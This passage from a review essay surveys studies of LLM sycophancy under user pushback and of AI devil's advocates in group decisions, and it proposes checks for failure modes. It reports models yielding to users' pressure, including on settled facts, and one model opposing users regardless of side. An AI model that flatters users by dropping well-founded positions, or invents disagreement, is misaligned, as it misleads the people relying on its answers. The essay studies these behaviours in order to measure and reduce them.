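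Models were also worse at judging what other people think when given the user's belief. In one check, GPT-4.1 had to pick which of two opinions had received more votes in a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral user and 71.2% of the time when given the user's belief. An assistant with this fault could include a dissenting view in its answer but misreport how many people share it.

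The matching step is the method's main weakness. When reviewers asked about it, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of the model's decisions, and they agreed with 80%. In most of the errors, the model accepted an opinion that was on the right topic but subtly different. If half of the 100 decisions were matches, up to 40% of those matches could be wrong.

Mundada and colleagues reply that the leniency affects every model, so comparisons between models still hold. But the leniency could still hide the failure that the pushback test is meant to detect. For example, a summary that mentions "effects on traffic" may count as including the objection even if readers can no longer tell from it that the traffic will move to their street. Testers should have people check the matches, especially in conversations with pushback.

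The reference views also come only from people who post on Reddit, who are disproportionately men.

### What happens when the user argues

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, studied how models respond to a single round of pushback. They wrote 198 conversations in which a user makes a contested claim, then insists on a stronger version without giving new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user in 73.2% of them. GPT-4o, which they tested on 100, did so in 81.4%.

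They also propose a score for whether disagreement survives the pressure:

$$\text{PRS} = \frac{1}{|T_P|} \sum_{t \in T_P} S_t \, G_t \, \tilde{R}_t$$

$T_P$ is the set of replies to pressure. $S_t$ is 1 if the reply acknowledges the limits of the view it expresses, and $G_t$ is 1 if it names the opposing view or evidence. $\tilde{R}_t$ is 1 if the model keeps its position and explains why, or changes it for a good reason. It is 0.5 if the model has some new reason but is mainly yielding to pressure, and 0 if it simply gives way.

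Suppose an assistant replies to three complaints about its answer on the maternity unit. In the first reply it does everything right and scores 1. In the second it acknowledges its limits and names the villagers' objection, but softens its position mostly to please the user, so it scores 0.5. In the third it keeps its position but no longer mentions the objection, so $G_t$ is 0 and the reply scores 0. The average is 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.21 and GPT-4o averaged 0.14.

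These results come from a small set of conversations and two models that are now old. In a third of the conversations the user's original claim was broadly correct, so moving toward the user was not always a mistake. The coders also recorded ambiguous changes of position as giving way, so the share of changes recorded that way (49.1% for Claude) is more likely too high than too low, although the paper calls it a lower bound. Still, the scores were lowest on interpersonal and professional questions, where a model has fewer facts to rely on, which is a bad sign for disputes about values.

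Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested 13 assistants in longer, five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, from abortion to Brazil's pension reform. A language model played a user who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. In one version, the user asked for the assistant's opinion with growing insistence. In the other, the user argued a case without ever asking for it. Another model then judged which side the assistant took in its last reply.

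An assistant counted as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up on the user's side both with the user who agreed and with the one who disagreed. These are the shares of topics on which that happened, for six of the 13:

| Assistant | User asks for an opinion | User argues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% |
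| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |
| Median of all 13 | 50% | 79% |

Both versions lasted five turns, so the rise comes from the arguing, not the length of the conversation. The paper describes the rates as two to three times higher, but the medians differ by a factor of about 1.6. Some assistants even gave way on settled facts such as evolution. But assistants varied widely enough to suggest that developers can train a model to maintain its position.

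A test with only one round of pushback would miss much of the assistant's shift toward the user's side. In a sample of conversations where the user took a side and kept asking for an opinion, the assistant's replies matched that side 22% of the time in the first turn and 71% in the fifth. When the user argued, the figures were 41% and 78%.

Results also depend on which model simulates the user. When an assistant already leaned one way, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded it to switch sides in 71% of conversations, while two weaker models did so in about 59%. Testing with a weaker model will therefore make an assistant look steadier than it is.

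The study measures which side an assistant takes, not which views it describes. An assistant could side with the user and still describe the objections, or stay neutral and describe none. Each user also presented only one side's arguments, which might well persuade a fair-minded listener. But an assistant that gives way to both sides isn't using what it knows about the other side's case. Results for single topics are unreliable because two runs of the same conversation got the same verdict only 79% of the time.

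### Effects on decisions

Keeping objections in an answer is worthwhile only if they help the reader. Better decisions, changed opinions and greater satisfaction are different benefits, and an assistant could provide one without the others.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* has the best evidence on decisions. In its experiment, 138 groups of three chose among job candidates in a hidden profile, as the students in Munich did. Without help, 15 of 46 groups (33%) agreed on the best candidate. With an AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 did (57%), and the result was the same when it wrote to each member privately. The facilitator did not know which candidate was best.

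This is a large improvement, but it cannot be attributed entirely to the devil's advocate. The facilitator also summarized the discussion and encouraged quiet members to speak, and no group had only the devil's advocate.

A group counted as correct, and earned a bonus, only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with a facilitator had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, and their members sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice. Some of the improvement may therefore come from groups in which two members would have been right anyway and the third switched to agree with them. The share of individual votes that were correct would help to settle this.

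Some evidence suggests that groups also used more information. Those with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. But groups with private facilitators did just as well while mentioning only 1.9, an increase that could be chance.

The extra agreement is welcome when a question has a right answer. In a dispute over car-free streets, it could mean that a minority stopped arguing before the others had understood its objection. The Habermas Machine carries a similar risk. Developers of such tools should ask group members privately what they think before and after the discussion. If public agreement rises much more than private agreement, people are going along with the group.

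### Effects on opinions

An assistant can also change what people think about questions that have no right answer. To judge whether such changes are healthy, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares them with the results of deliberative polls. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts, and answers the same survey before and after.

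In the study, 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models. Three-quarters of them discussed policy proposals on a topic such as voting reform, climate or how chatbots should behave, and the rest talked about travel. The 65 proposals came from four earlier polls. Conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

On average, opinions tended to move the way they had in the deliberative polls. Conversations about travel showed no such pattern, so merely talking to a chatbot does not explain it. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the conversations with models did not. People's opinions became slightly more spread out, though not clearly more than in the travel group.

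Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The difference may also arise because people in a deliberative poll hear objections from neighbours who believe what they are saying, and sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. The study did not vary how much disagreement the models reported, so it shows that ordinary conversations with a model can influence people in a fairly healthy direction, but not that surfacing disagreement improves that influence.

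### Effects on satisfaction

People seem to like having an AI devil's advocate in a group, at least for a short time. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put 48 Koreans into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and a "junior" whose bonus the seniors would supposedly decide. The groups chose whom to promote and which company to sign a contract with. In one of their two discussions, GPT-4o raised a counterargument after every eight messages.

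Juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, and seniors' from 5.7 to 6.2. One junior was glad not to be the only person with a different opinion. But people did not feel significantly safer speaking up, and the tasks had no right answer, so it is unclear whether the decisions improved.

In a later experiment with 96 people, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* found that the atmosphere and satisfaction improved when the AI raised its own counterarguments. When the AI could also present the junior's private objections as its own ideas, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. An assistant that passes on someone's dissent should therefore ask that person how it felt, as well as count the objections that reached the group.

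### How failure shows in use

An assistant can do well on all these tests and still disappoint the people who use it. The table lists five ways this could happen, with a proposed check for each.

| Failure | What the user sees | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Token objection | "Of course, some people disagree" | Show raters the objection without the question, and ask which of ten questions it belongs to |
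| Weak version of the opposing case | The villagers "are attached to their local unit", with nothing about the danger on the road | Show people who hold the view an unlabelled pair of statements, one by the assistant and one by a fellow holder, and ask which puts their case better |
| Invented disagreement | The assistant objects to whatever the user says | Tell it about the same dispute from each side, and add some settled questions |
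| Answer too long to read | The main objection comes in the sixth paragraph | After people read at their own pace, remove the text and ask them for the strongest objection |
| Users leave | They take the next question to a more agreeable assistant | Give people two assistants for a month, and record which one they choose after a disagreement |

An objection is too vague to help anyone if raters cannot tell which question it belongs to. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied a similar standard when they told coders to ignore phrases such as "it depends" and reminders that the speaker is an AI.

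In the check for weak versions, the assistant's statement of a view should win about half of the comparisons if it is as good as one written by someone who holds the view. If it wins only 20 in 100, the assistant is presenting a weak case. The tester should repeat this check on summaries written after the user pushes back, because the assistant may keep an objection but weaken it.

Training an assistant to resist users can make it quarrelsome. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tests for this by giving a model each party's account of a personal conflict and asking whether the narrator was in the wrong. A model that clears both narrators is being sycophantic. One that blames both is being too critical, though this is not always an error, since sometimes both people have behaved badly. The study's model made the two errors at similar rates.

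Claude Haiku 4.5, the steadiest assistant in the Brazilian experiment, rarely gave way when users argued, but on as many as 21% of topics it opposed the user whichever side the user took. A developer who looked only at its low rate of sycophancy would miss this.

People can also stop reading objections that are short but frequent. A senior in the Korean experiment said the AI's counterarguments prompted some thought at first but were easier to ignore as the discussion went on. The memory check should therefore cover the tenth answer a user reads as well as the first. If readers remember the objection just as well from a shorter version, the developer should use that version.

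The risk that users will leave is the hardest to judge because none of these experiments followed people afterwards. PARETO's participants approved of balanced answers almost as much as answers that took their side. This is encouraging, but they were rating a single answer in a study, not choosing an assistant to keep using. Ratings may also be a poor measure of an assistant's effect on people. In DeliberationBench, participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, but it influenced their opinions about as much as the others did.

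The two assistants in the month-long comparison should differ only in whether they drop their objections when the user pushes back. If people abandon the persistent assistant mainly after vague or long-winded objections, the developer can improve the writing. If they also abandon it after good objections, the company will lose users by keeping disagreement in the answers, and its managers will have to decide whether to accept that.
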